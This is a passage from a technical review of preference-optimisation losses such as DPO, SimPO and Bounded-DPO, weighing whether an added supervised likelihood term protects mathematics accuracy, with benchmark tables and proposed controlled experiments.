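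A smaller learning rate also limits drift, perhaps more effectively than a supervised term. After users reported that the published Llama-3 models had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues repeated the SimPO training at lower rates. On GSM8K, this time tested without worked examples, the original chat model solved 78.5 per cent of the problems, and the published SimPO model, trained at a rate of 10⁻⁶, solved 57.4 per cent. A model trained at half that rate with no supervised term solved 77.0 per cent. It also had a higher chat win rate than the model trained with the NLL term at the original rate.

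Those results depend on the settings the group chose for SimPO. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaPO* that researchers tune SimPO's learning rate and its two other main settings to maximize the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Tuning this way doesn't rule out learning rates that damage mathematics. For Llama-3 instruct, it led to a rate of 10⁻⁶, the highest in the range. But a low rate doesn't always prevent the damage. The Mistral base model lost six points under SimPO at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tried.

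Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, kept its accuracy without either remedy. It solved 87.4 per cent of GSM8K before preference training, 88.5 per cent after DPO, and between 87.4 and 88.3 per cent after SimPO at three learning rates. Meng and colleagues suspect that a difference between the Gemma and Llama models explains this, but they do not identify it.

### Smaller losses in a later comparison

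*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four kinds of starting model after training on UltraFeedback prompts. It proposes Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which ignores the reference model's preference when that model gives the rejected answer a higher likelihood than the chosen one, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. On those pairs, training therefore continues to push until the trained model itself ranks the answers correctly. None of the three losses compared contains a supervised term. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, again with five worked examples.

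| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3 base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

DPO lowered Llama-3 instruct's score by 1.3 points here, compared with 18.9 in the first experiment by Meng and colleagues and 14.2 with their re-ranked answers. Some of this difference may come from the testing. Both groups started from the same official Llama-3 chat model and tested it with five examples, but one scored it at 68.69 per cent and the other at 74.8. Differences in prompt format or in how the test software extracts the final answer could cause this, and Meng and colleagues say mismatched chat templates may explain their low scores.

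Training choices may account for the rest. Yuan, Yu and colleagues selected each method's learning rate and beta by its loss on held-out preference pairs, not by chat win rate. They also reused some of the models that Meng and colleagues had published, without listing which ones. If they reused the DPO model, the whole discrepancy would come from differences in testing. Either way, the larger figure is not a reliable estimate of how much DPO on chat data usually lowers accuracy on mathematics.

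On GSM8K, HyPO scored below the starting model in all four rows, and below both DPO and SimPO in the two Llama-3 rows. These scores don't support the group's conclusion that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task relative to the baselines.

They also trained a Llama-3 base model with DPO plus an NLL term on the chosen chat replies. This could have been the most direct test of the question, but they do not report GSM8K for this model. They report only chat win rates and how often the model gave the chosen reply a higher likelihood than the rejected one, which rose from 55.9 to 56.3 per cent.

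### A guarantee that weakens outside the chat data

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives DPO+NLL from a theory about a related danger, that a model may learn to favour answers whose quality the training has overestimated. This can happen because preference data give little information about the quality of answers they rarely include. The goal is to find the model with the highest reward, relative to a baseline set of answers, under the least favourable reward function that still fits the preferences reasonably well. Under certain conditions, this model also minimizes the DPO loss plus the negative log-likelihood of the baseline answers. If these are the chosen answers, the result is DPO+NLL in its summed form, with alpha equal to η × β, where η sets the weight of the reward relative to the fit to the data.

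The theory bounds how far the trained model's reward can fall short of a good model's, if the preference data cover the good model's answers. For prompts like those in the training data, the bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. For other prompts, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in training. If a type of word problem is a thousand times rarer in the chat data than in the mathematics test, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker. If the chat data contain no such problems, there is no guarantee. The actual shortfall may be smaller than the bound, so the likelihood term may still help in practice, but the theory gives little reason to expect protection on problems unlike the training prompts.

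In the same paper, the supervised term did help a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K. Accuracy was 45.4 per cent for the reference model, 45.3 after DPO and 49.9 after DPO with the term. DPO alone caused no measurable loss, so the term raised accuracy rather than protecting it. The gain over DPO is about 2.4 standard errors, and each method appears to have been trained only once. How far this result applies to purely conversational data depends on how much mathematics the preference pairs contained.

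The term was also surprisingly weak to have produced an effect of that size. The paper's text gives η as 0.005. With that value in the paper's formula, the upward weight on the chosen answer starts only 1 per cent above the downward weight on the rejected one. A list of training settings seems to give larger values, but even an η of 0.05 would raise the initial difference to only 10 per cent. Either the code weighted the term more heavily than the formula implies, or chance contributed to the gain.

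The SimPO test and Leng and colleagues' Gemma runs on general instructions are stronger evidence of protection, because training without the supervised term did serious damage in both. In the Gemma-2 results and the later DPO results for Llama-3 instruct, there was almost no damage for the term to prevent.

### Supervising mathematics instead

A developer who wants to protect mathematics could keep the chat preference pairs but apply the supervised term to correct mathematical solutions. Each update would then add the negative log-likelihood of some of these solutions to the preference loss. In the gradient formula, the extra push on a test solution would depend on its overlap with another mathematical solution, which is much more likely to be positive than its overlap with a chat reply.

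The supervised runs by Dokmeci and colleagues suggest that a likelihood term on mathematics solutions could protect accuracy, at least when the model wrote the solutions itself. Accuracy on MATH stayed within two points of its starting value in those runs, and protection doesn't require improvement. But the runs included no training on chat preferences, so they do not show how many solutions would be needed to offset its effect.

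Developers could also add pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the preference data. This would teach the model to avoid particular mistakes and bring mathematical prompts within the range that the theory's guarantee covers. It would also expose the correct solutions to likelihood displacement, which chat pairs don't do directly. Developers would then have more reason to include a supervised term, because it would act on the solutions themselves.

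Neither Meng and colleagues nor Yuan, Yu and colleagues added mathematics examples to their chat data, so their results can't be used to rank these options. A controlled comparison would start every run from the same model and the same chat pairs. One run would apply the supervised term to chat replies, another would apply it to an equal number of tokens of mathematical solutions, and a third would add mathematical pairs. A fourth would use a lower learning rate and no added term, since lowering the learning rate alone preserved nearly all of Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K.

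## Is a higher likelihood of correct solutions what protects accuracy?

Adding a supervised term clearly protected or improved accuracy on mathematics in some experiments and had no effect in others. The term is usually added to keep correct solutions likely, but at least three other explanations fit the good results, and they lead to different advice. If keeping correct solutions likely is what protects accuracy, any loss that does so will work. But developers should correct the settings and leave the loss unchanged if the problem was that DPO was badly tuned.

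### Four explanations and their predictions

According to the displacement explanation, plain DPO hurts accuracy because it makes correct solutions less likely, and the supervised likelihood term helps because it prevents this. If so, accuracy should rise and fall with the likelihood of the chosen solutions. A loss that keeps them likely in another way should help just as much, and the term should not improve accuracy in runs where their likelihood wouldn't fall without it.

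According to the supervision explanation, the likelihood term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning inside another loss, and the model improves because it imitates correct solutions. The term could therefore help even if preference training didn't lower the likelihood of those solutions. The benefit should depend on how much the model can still learn from them, and an equal amount of training on other correct solutions should work about as well.

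The over-optimisation explanation is that a finite and sometimes noisy set of preference pairs is an imperfect guide to which solutions are good, so training hard on it can lower the loss without improving the model's solutions. The likelihood term would help by keeping the model close to solutions that the data support. If this is right, accuracy without the term should rise and then fall while the margin keeps growing, and the term should matter most when pairs are few or noisy.

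Finally, plain DPO may have been run with too high a learning rate, too low a beta or too many passes over the data. If that explains the likelihood term's advantage, tuning plain DPO with equal care should eliminate it.

### Raising the likelihood is not enough

Cho and colleagues found that DPO+NLL did no better than DPO on GSM8K. This would be evidence against the displacement explanation if the NLL term raised the likelihood of correct solutions in that run. It probably did, but this can't be confirmed from their likelihood curves, which come from a 100-pass run on a small part of UltraFeedback, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times higher than in the GSM8K runs.

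After that extreme run, Cho and colleagues asked each model to solve X² + 3 = 12. The DPO+NLL model produced a long string of false equations between fractions. Plain DPO repeated one line endlessly, DPO-Positive answered 0.8, and Bounded-DPO found 3 and −3 after a muddled step. This is a single prompt, and the training replies were chat answers rather than solutions, but it shows that a model can learn its chosen answers almost by heart and still fail at simple algebra.

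Stronger evidence comes from supervised training on actual solutions. In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 30,000 NuminaMath problems with solutions. They then sampled 16 answers to each problem in six mathematics tests. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the six tests and the results for two of them.

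| Training | Average of six tests | MATH selection | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 39.0 | 19.2 |
| SFT | 13.8 | 41.5 | 12.0 |
| SFT weighted by token probability | 26.3 | 64.0 | 26.9 |
| SFT weighted by information gain | 31.5 | 68.4 | 32.1 |

Supervised training raises the likelihood of its training solutions by design, yet here it lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points. The drop wasn't due to chance in training, since five runs with different random seeds all scored between 13.8 and 14.3. It persisted with anything from 1,000 to 100,000 training solutions. The seven-billion-parameter version did gain from the same training, but only from 17.2 to 19.7 per cent.

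The last two rows of the table use the same solutions but weight each token's loss separately. One method multiplies the loss by the model's current probability for that token. The other, which Gu and colleagues propose, compares the token's probability under a frozen copy of the model with and without the problem statement in front of it. This gives a high weight to tokens that depend on the problem and a low weight to those that merely continue the preceding text. The average weight was only 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 1 in ordinary SFT, and the model ended up more than twice as accurate. Accuracy evidently depends on which tokens the training makes more likely, and an NLL term that weights every token of a solution equally doesn't account for this.

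Part of the improvement probably comes from more consistent answers. Probability weighting raised the average score by almost ten points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 51.6 to 49.0 per cent. The information-gain method raised both figures.

A chosen solution can also gain probability without much benefit if a competing answer gains too. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 responses to "11 × 12 = ?" from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used the five most likely correct responses as chosen answers and five incorrect ones as rejected answers, but left out the most likely response overall. Plain DPO made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the left-out response more likely. The group treats this as a failure, though it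 would be one only if that response was wrong.

Such a shift could lower accuracy. Suppose the chosen correct solutions to a problem hold 10 per cent of the probability, other correct solutions hold 25 per cent, and one wrong answer holds 40 per cent. If training moves these to 15, 15 and 55 per cent, a plot of the chosen solutions' likelihood would show a 50 per cent increase, but the model's chance of a correct answer would fall from 35 to 30 per cent.

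### Bounded-DPO raises likelihood without a supervised term

Higher likelihood might still be necessary for good accuracy, even if it isn't sufficient. Bounded-DPO is a useful case because it contains no NLL term and still had the highest GSM8K score in the comparison by Cho and colleagues. With w for the mixture weight, its loss is

Bounded-DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log (p(y_c) / p_ref(y_c)) − log (p_mix(y_r) / p_ref(y_r))])

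p_mix(y_r) = w × p(y_r) + (1 − w) × p_ref(y_r)

The mixture's probability for the rejected answer never drops below (1 − w) × p_ref(y_r), which limits the gain from making that answer less likely. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, this loss is lowest only when the chosen answer has probability 1 and the rejected answer has probability 0. DPO's loss is also lowest there, but it is just as low when the chosen answer has probability 0.1, as long as the rejected answer has probability 0.

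They also prove a lower bound on the chosen answer's probability during training. The loss falls only if p(y_c) / p_mix(y_r) rises. Training starts from the reference model, where this ratio is p_ref(y_c) / p_ref(y_r), so as long as the loss keeps falling,

p(y_c) ≥ p_ref(y_c) × p_mix(y_r) / p_ref(y_r) ≥ (1 − w) × p_ref(y_c)

With an equal mixture, the chosen answer keeps at least half of its original probability. In the earlier worked pair, its log-likelihood could fall from −40 to no lower than −40.7, whereas it fell to −45 under DPO. At the values reached under DPO, the Bounded-DPO loss would be 0.931, well above its starting value of 0.693. If the chosen log-likelihood instead rose to −35 and the rejected one fell to −50, the loss would be 0.448.

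The proof assumes a single pair and a loss that falls at every step. Real training averages the loss over thousands of pairs, and that average can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the proof's guarantee doesn't extend to individual solutions.

The method still tends to work because of how it weights the two answers. Bounded-DPO pushes the chosen answer up with the usual weight β × σ(−m), where m is now the bounded margin, and pushes the rejected answer down with that weight multiplied by w × p(y_r) / p_mix(y_r). With an equal mixture, the ratio of upward to downward weight starts at 2, inside the illustrative range of 1.5 to 2.2 where the chosen answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it. The ratio rises to 3 when the rejected answer has lost half its probability, and to 11 when it has lost nine tenths.

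An NLL term strengthens the upward push on likelihood and Bounded-DPO weakens the downward push, so both shift the balance in the same direction. In the long UltraFeedback run, Bounded-DPO made the chosen answers more likely, lowering their NLL even though its loss has no NLL term. Its GSM8K score is therefore evidence that a developer can protect accuracy without an NLL term, but it doesn't show that accuracy can be protected without making the chosen answers more likely. Even the evidence that the NLL term is unnecessary is tentative, because Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO could be due to chance.

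Bounded-DPO also kept the model closest to its starting point. On the same long run, Cho and colleagues measured an average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model of 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO+NLL, 240 for DPO-Positive and 177 for Bounded-DPO. DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO, which drifted least, also have the two best GSM8K scores. This may well be a coincidence, because there are only four methods, the gaps in accuracy are small, and the two measurements come from different training data. Still, less drift explains the ranking at least as well as higher likelihood does.

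### Protection against overestimated answers

The over-optimisation explanation has a formal version in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, the source of the guarantee discussed in the previous section. It scores a candidate model by

score = min over r of { η × E[r(y) − r(y′) − β × KL] + L(r) }

Here r is a possible reward function, y is an answer from the candidate model, and y′ is an answer from a baseline. KL is the candidate's divergence from the reference model, and L(r) measures how badly r fits the preference pairs. The aim is to find the candidate with the highest score.

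The supervised term emerges in three steps, provided that one can swap the order of the two optimisations and choose the reward function first.

1. For a fixed r, the best model is the one from which DPO starts its own derivation, so r(y) = β × log (p(y) / p_ref(y)) + β × log Z.
2. This model's expected reward minus β × KL is exactly β × log Z. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels log Z and leaves −β × log (p(y′) / p_ref(y′)), averaged over the baseline answers. Apart from a constant, this is β times their negative log-likelihood.
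3. L(r) becomes the DPO loss, because log Z also cancels between the two answers of each pair. The total is the DPO loss plus η × β times the NLL of the baseline answers.

In this derivation, the supervised term penalizes moving probability away from answers that the developer already trusts. The penalty applies whether or not DPO would have lowered the likelihood of those answers, so the theorem doesn't depend on displacement. The theorem also doesn't require the trusted answers to be the chosen ones.

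The theorem is about expected reward under uncertainty from finite data. It includes nothing specific to mathematics, such as the number of steps in a solution or how an early error spoils the result. It also doesn't show that an NLL term works better than a higher beta or stopping training earlier. The derivation describes the model that minimises the whole loss, and real training on long solutions never reaches that model.

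An answer key removes most of the noise from the labels, although a few lucky guesses still pass as correct. It doesn't remove the uncertainty about text outside the data, so over-optimisation is still possible on mathematical pairs, but it should be weaker there than on chat preferences, where the labels are also noisy. Yet the largest gain from an NLL term came from the checked pairs of Pang and colleagues. They also chose the length of training on held-out problems, so their result fits the over-optimisation explanation poorly.

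Accuracy that rises and then collapses, as it did with tree-search data and in some of the Qwen3 runs, fits that explanation better. But displacement could produce the same curve if the likelihood started to fall late in training. Jian and colleagues observed such a late fall in a small Qwen model, where the log-likelihood of the chosen answers rose slowly and then declined. The gradient formula from the first section correctly predicts when the decline began. So we can't use the timing of a collapse to decide between the two explanations, and stopping early would help under either.

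### Evidence from other repairs

Jian and colleagues' Stable Preference Optimization adds two penalties to DPO. The first applies whenever the supervised loss on correct solutions exceeds the lowest value that a short supervised update can reach. The second applies whenever the rejected answer's gradient has a larger norm than the chosen answer's. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
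|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| SFT, then Stable Preference Optimization | 49.3 | 54.4 |

Plain DPO lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 8.9 points, more than four standard errors on the usual 1,319 test problems. The change in the Llama model's accuracy was within sampling error. The new method beat supervised training alone on both models, by 5.0 and 3.9 points, or about 2 to 2.5 standard errors.

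The gradient penalty is especially relevant because it acts directly on displacement. By the same gradient formula, a DPO step can't make the chosen answer less likely if the chosen answer's gradient is at least as long as the rejected answer's. By Jian and colleagues' own formula, the penalty mainly protects chosen answers, though they describe it as a safeguard against making rejected answers more likely. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed when they varied the penalty's weight, but it improved noticeably as they raised the weight of the supervised term, before falling slightly at the highest values.

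This favours the supervision explanation, but the supervised part also raises the likelihood of the chosen answers, so the gradient penalty may have had nothing left to correct. Adding an ordinary NLL term to DPO brought only modest improvements on GSM8K in the same study, which is harder to explain because the new method applies much the same term to the model's main weights. The learning rate may be the reason, since the new method ran at 10⁻⁵ and plain DPO at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the paper reports no search over DPO's settings. The new method also trains a separate set of small added weights, known as adapters, for the preferences. Because the two methods differ in so many ways, the 13.9-point gap between them in the Qwen model can't measure the effect of likelihood.

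*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) isolates the effect of a supervised term more cleanly, but on chat data. Its loss uses no reference model and combines an NLL term on the chosen answer, a penalty that keeps tokens of the rejected answer from becoming extremely unlikely, and a preference term that switches off once the gap between the two answers is wide enough. Afanasyev and Iov trained Gemma3-4B on UltraFeedback and removed one component at a time. Removing the NLL term caused the largest drop on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, from 6.15 to 5.21, which is almost back to plain DPO's 5.15. On Arena-Hard, a second chat test, the score fell from 13.1 to 11.1, with a margin of error of about one point on each figure.

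Removing the penalty that protects the rejected answer also lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.41 points. Afanasyev and Iov suggest that rejected answers contain valid language and partly correct reasoning, which training shouldn't suppress. If the same holds for mathematics, where a wrong solution may contain nine correct steps and one bad one, then a loss needs to protect more than the likelihood of the chosen solution. Afanasyev and Iov measured chat quality, not accuracy on mathematics, so their experiments can't settle this. They also infer the drop in likelihood under SimPO from its poor scores.

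Filtering the data could give a sharper test, since it can reduce displacement without adding supervision. In Razin and colleagues' chat experiments, plain DPO made the chosen answers more likely when it trained only on the pairs with the lowest similarity scores. A developer could select pairs of mathematical solutions the same way and compare plain DPO on them with DPO+NLL on an equal number of unselected pairs. If displacement is the whole explanation, the two models should be about equally accurate. Adding the NLL term to the filtered run would show whether it still helps when the likelihood of the chosen solutions does not fall without it.

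Such a filter might remove valuable data, though. Two solutions that differ in a single wrong step show precisely where the mistake is, but the model is likely to represent them similarly. Accuracy could therefore drop after filtering because good examples were lost.

### Which explanations remain?

A higher likelihood of correct solutions doesn't always bring higher accuracy. Supervised training on NuminaMath solutions raised the likelihood but not the accuracy, which rules out the simplest form of the displacement explanation. A weaker form remains plausible, in which large falls in likelihood reduce accuracy but rises above the starting level add little. This fits the runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, where the likelihood barely fell and the NLL term made no difference, but not the MATH runs of Pang and colleagues, where the term added five points even though plain DPO hadn't lowered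 the likelihood.

Supervision explains that gain more naturally, as well as why the source of the solutions and the model's earlier training might matter. But fine-tuning before DPO didn't bring the same benefit, so supervision would have to act while the preference loss is changing the model.

Bad tuning explains much of the damage in the chat experiments, where halving SimPO's learning rate preserved nearly all of Llama-3's accuracy. It poorly explains the first GSM8K result, since Pang and colleagues searched the same shared settings for both losses. The success of a lower learning rate also doesn't rule out displacement as a cause, because smaller steps reduce the fall in likelihood too. Over-optimisation remains possible, but none of these experiments tests it separately.

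The most useful experiment would separate the effect of preventing a fall in the likelihood of correct solutions from the effect of adding supervision. All runs would start from the same model and use the same pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and each loss would get an equal search over learning rate, beta and training length.

| Loss | Stops the fall in likelihood | Supervises correct solutions |
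|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no |
| DPO-Positive | yes | only below the reference level |
| DPO plus NLL on other correct solutions | not directly | yes |
| DPO plus NLL on the chosen solutions | yes | yes |

If displacement is the cause, DPO-Positive should match the last row, and the NLL term on other solutions should do worse. If supervision is the cause, the NLL term on other solutions should match the last row instead. If tuning is the cause, all four should perform alike. Repeating the runs with a quarter of the pairs would test over-optimisation. If that is the cause, the term should help more with fewer pairs.

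Training on other correct solutions may also raise the likelihood of the chosen ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both, so the experimenters would have to track likelihood in every run. They should also measure the likelihood of correct solutions that were never in the training data, to see whether the model is becoming more likely to solve problems or only to repeat particular texts. GSM8K alone would be too small, because most effects measured since 2024 on pairs of right and wrong solutions are no larger than its sampling error.

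## What do the terms trade away?

A supervised term trains the model to reproduce the whole text of the chosen answers, including parts unrelated to solving the problem. This could move the model too far from its starting point, weaken what it learns from the preferences, make its solutions less varied, or teach it the flaws in the chosen answers. Tests of chat quality and instruction following show no clear loss from adding an NLL term to DPO at a well-chosen weight. There is much less evidence on variety and flaws, because the main experiments did not measure either with and without the term.

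### Drift from the reference model

Cho and colleagues warn that an NLL term strong enough to repair DPO can make the model deviate significantly from its reference copy. Their evidence comes from the extreme run of 100 passes over a small part of UltraFeedback, in which DPO+NLL made the model assign the chosen replies a probability close to 1.

However, adding the NLL term did not increase drift from the reference model in this run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 347 with the term and 372 for plain DPO. Drift is therefore a disadvantage of DPO+NLL only in comparison with DPO-Positive or Bounded-DPO. Cho and colleagues describe DPO-Positive as closely aligned with the reference model, but its divergence was still about two thirds of plain DPO's.

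Similar divergences can also come from very different changes. If a model learns to give one answer with certainty, its divergence from the reference model on that prompt equals minus the reference model's log-likelihood for that answer. The 100-token solution in the worked example started at a log-likelihood of −40, so memorising it would produce a divergence of 40. A chat reply of several hundred tokens can easily start at −300, so memorised replies could account for much of the 347. Plain DPO can't have reached 372 this way, because it made the chosen replies less likely. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected replies fell during the run, so the model must have shifted probability to text outside the training pairs.

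These figures are weak evidence about ordinary training. In their main UltraFeedback runs, Cho and colleagues used all 64,000 pairs for up to three passes. The extreme run made about a third as many updates as three such passes, but it used only about 640 pairs and a far higher learning rate, so the model had far more opportunity to memorise individual replies.

The run shows what each loss does if training continues long enough, which is a reason to limit the number of passes. Cho and colleagues report no divergence for their ordinary runs. In an appendix, they say that models tend to stay aligned with the reference in practice under aggressive training, citing this same run. That is hard to reconcile with their warning about DPO+NLL.

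When a model is trained in rounds, its drift from the original can accumulate, with or without an NLL term. Pang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round, so the loss in the fourth round did not penalise distance from the original chat model. They tested each model only on the kind of problem it had trained on, and they say it is unclear how the method would perform on general instructions. Their GSM8K model may have lost some of its ability to chat, which these tests would not have detected.

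### Chat quality and instruction following

If the NLL term shifts training from comparing answers toward imitating them, people may like the model's answers less. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested this on a Llama-3 base model after supervised fine-tuning, using the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. A GPT-4 model judges whether the trained model's reply is better than one by GPT-4. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long replies.

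With DPO alone, the model won 24.3 per cent of comparisons after length control and 21.9 per cent without it. Adding the NLL term at its best weight raised the length-controlled rate to 26.1 per cent and left the other unchanged. Slightly shorter replies of similar quality could explain the increase, but the group does not report reply length.

This is weak evidence of a benefit because the group chose the best of five weights using AlpacaEval itself. Even if all five models were equally good, picking the highest score could add a point or two. The group doesn't report scores for the other four weights, and one of them may well have lowered the win rate. The result shows only that at least one weight caused no visible harm.

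Instruction following shows no decline either. Cho and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The score averages four measures, strict and loose accuracy for single instructions and for whole prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
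| SFT only | 23.03 | not reported |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| ORPO | 25.81 | not reported |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

DPO+NLL scored higher than DPO by 0.7 points in the small model and 0.8 in the large one. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is between 2 and 3 points, so none of the preference losses is reliably better than another here. The added term could still lower the score by one or two points without this comparison detecting it, but a large drop is unlikely. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported scores at the best learning rate and number of passes for each loss, so the scores describe well-tuned training.

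Supervised terms look worse in comparisons between whole losses. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard results from Yuan, Yu and colleagues for DPO and for CPO, which has a supervised term and no reference model.

| Starting model | Length-controlled wins, DPO | Length-controlled wins, CPO | Raw wins, DPO | Raw wins, CPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 22.6 | 13.1 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
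| Mistral instruct | 35.1 | 34.9 | 31.4 | 39.9 | 15.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3 base | 24.3 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 40.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 40.4 | 31.5 | 30.0 |

CPO and SLiC-HF, which both include a supervised term, trail DPO in all four length-controlled comparisons. But CPO beats DPO in two of the four raw comparisons and one of the four on Arena-Hard. CPO also has no reference model, which could explain its deficit just as well as the supervised term could. The experiment that added an NLL term to DPO is better evidence because it changed nothing else in the loss, and it showed no deficit.

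Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using a reward model as the judge. On one chat dataset, ORPO's answers beat DPO's in 41.7 per cent of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4 per cent at 350 million and 70.9 per cent at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 48.8, 50.5 and 57.8 per cent. ORPO was worse or about equal in the two smaller models and better in the largest, but all three are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

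Hong and colleagues also found a possible trade-off between mathematics and open-ended writing. They trained Mistral-7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback and compared lambda values of 0.1 and 1.0 on MT-Bench. The lower value, which gives the supervised term relatively more weight, produced better scores in mathematics, reasoning and extracting information from text, while the higher value did better in the humanities, role-play and general questions about science and technology.

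They attribute this to the model adapting too closely to the chosen replies when lambda is high. That conflicts with their own likelihood curves, in which the chosen replies became less likely at a lambda of 1.0. A simpler explanation is that mathematics suffers more than open-ended replies when the preference term outweighs the supervised one, because open-ended replies have many acceptable wordings. But MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the pattern needs a larger test. If it holds, a developer who gives the supervised term more weight to protect mathematics should expect slightly worse open-ended replies.

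### Do the solutions become less varied?

Variety matters when a developer can sample many solutions and keep the best, or when a later training round needs both correct and incorrect attempts. In theory, an NLL term could reduce variety or preserve it. Suppose a model produces one correct derivation 30 per cent of the time, another 10 per cent of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. If it is trained on its own correct samples and fits them perfectly, it will stop producing wrong solutions and will produce the two derivations 75 and 25 per cent of the time, the same three-to-one ratio as before.

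That outcome requires enough samples to include both derivations. If only the common one appears among the chosen solutions, the term raises only that derivation's probability. In Pang and colleagues' data, a problem that the model never solved had the same human-written solution in all ten pairs, so the term taught a single derivation where exploration was most needed. Plain DPO can also reduce variety, because the squeezing effect concentrates probability on the most likely token.

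Pang and colleagues provide indirect evidence about variety through majority voting, in which the model writes 32 solutions to a problem and the most common final answer is taken as its answer. Voting can't help if all 32 solutions reach the same answer, so a shrinking gain from voting could indicate less variety. The last column of the table gives this gain as a share of the problems that the model failed in a single attempt.

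| Test and model | Single attempt | Majority of 32 | Gain in points | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before training | 55.6 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 34% |
| GSM8K, after round 4 | 81.6 | 88.7 | 7.1 | 39% |
| ARC-Challenge, before training | 77.8 | 82.9 | 5.1 | 23% |
| ARC-Challenge, after round 3 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 1.2 | 9% |
| MATH, before training | 12.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 7% |
| MATH, after round 3 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 8.3 | 10% |

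In percentage points, the gain from voting halved on GSM8K after training, almost vanished on ARC and grew on MATH. A ceiling effect can explain the drop on GSM8K, because the untrained model failed 44.4 per cent of the problems and the trained one only 18.4 per cent, which left fewer for voting to correct. As a share of failures, the gain rose slightly on GSM8K and MATH and fell on ARC.

This share is not a perfect correction either. The problems that a better model still fails are probably harder, so voting should fix fewer of them even if the answers stayed as varied. Voting also depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, voting will usually pick the correct answer when the errors are spread over many answers, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. On a four-option test such as ARC, errors can spread over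 only three answers.

The first round of DPO+NLL may have mainly taught the model to give the answer it already gave most often, which would raise accuracy by reducing the variety of its answers. After that round, the model scored 73.1 per cent on GSM8K, 84.8 on ARC and 17.7 on MATH in a single attempt. Before training, its majority votes had scored 70.7, 82.9 and 18.8, a difference of less than three points on every test. The match may be a coincidence, and later rounds scored clearly higher than the original votes, so this effect can't explain all of the gains.

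These results don't isolate the effect of the NLL term, because Pang and colleagues report voting scores only for the untrained model and the later rounds of the full method, not for plain DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Any loss of variety could come from the preference pairs, the repeated rounds or the NLL term.

A more direct measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60 per cent of its attempts and another in 5 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 32.5 to 45.5 per cent. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 32 attempts drops from 81 to 28 per cent, so pass@32 falls from about 90 to 64 per cent.

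Gu and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect in their supervised experiments, where weighting tokens by their probability raised average accuracy but slightly lowered pass@16. Their other weighting raised both, so supervised training can raise accuracy without lowering pass@16. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report pass@k. Measuring it for DPO and DPO+NLL on the same pairs would show how much the added term reduces variety.

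To measure variety in chat replies, Hong and colleagues sampled several replies to each of 160 prompts, converted them into vectors with an embedding model, and calculated the average cosine similarity, which is higher when replies are more alike.

| Model | Same prompt, SFT then DPO | Same prompt, ORPO | Different prompts, SFT then DPO | Different prompts, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.801 | 0.891 | 0.602 | 0.517 |
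| Llama-2-7B | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.566 | 0.509 |

Compared with the DPO models, ORPO gave more similar replies to the same prompt and more varied replies across different prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and gives replies more specific to the instruction. This would help someone who wants a single relevant reply but hinder someone who wants many different attempts at one problem.

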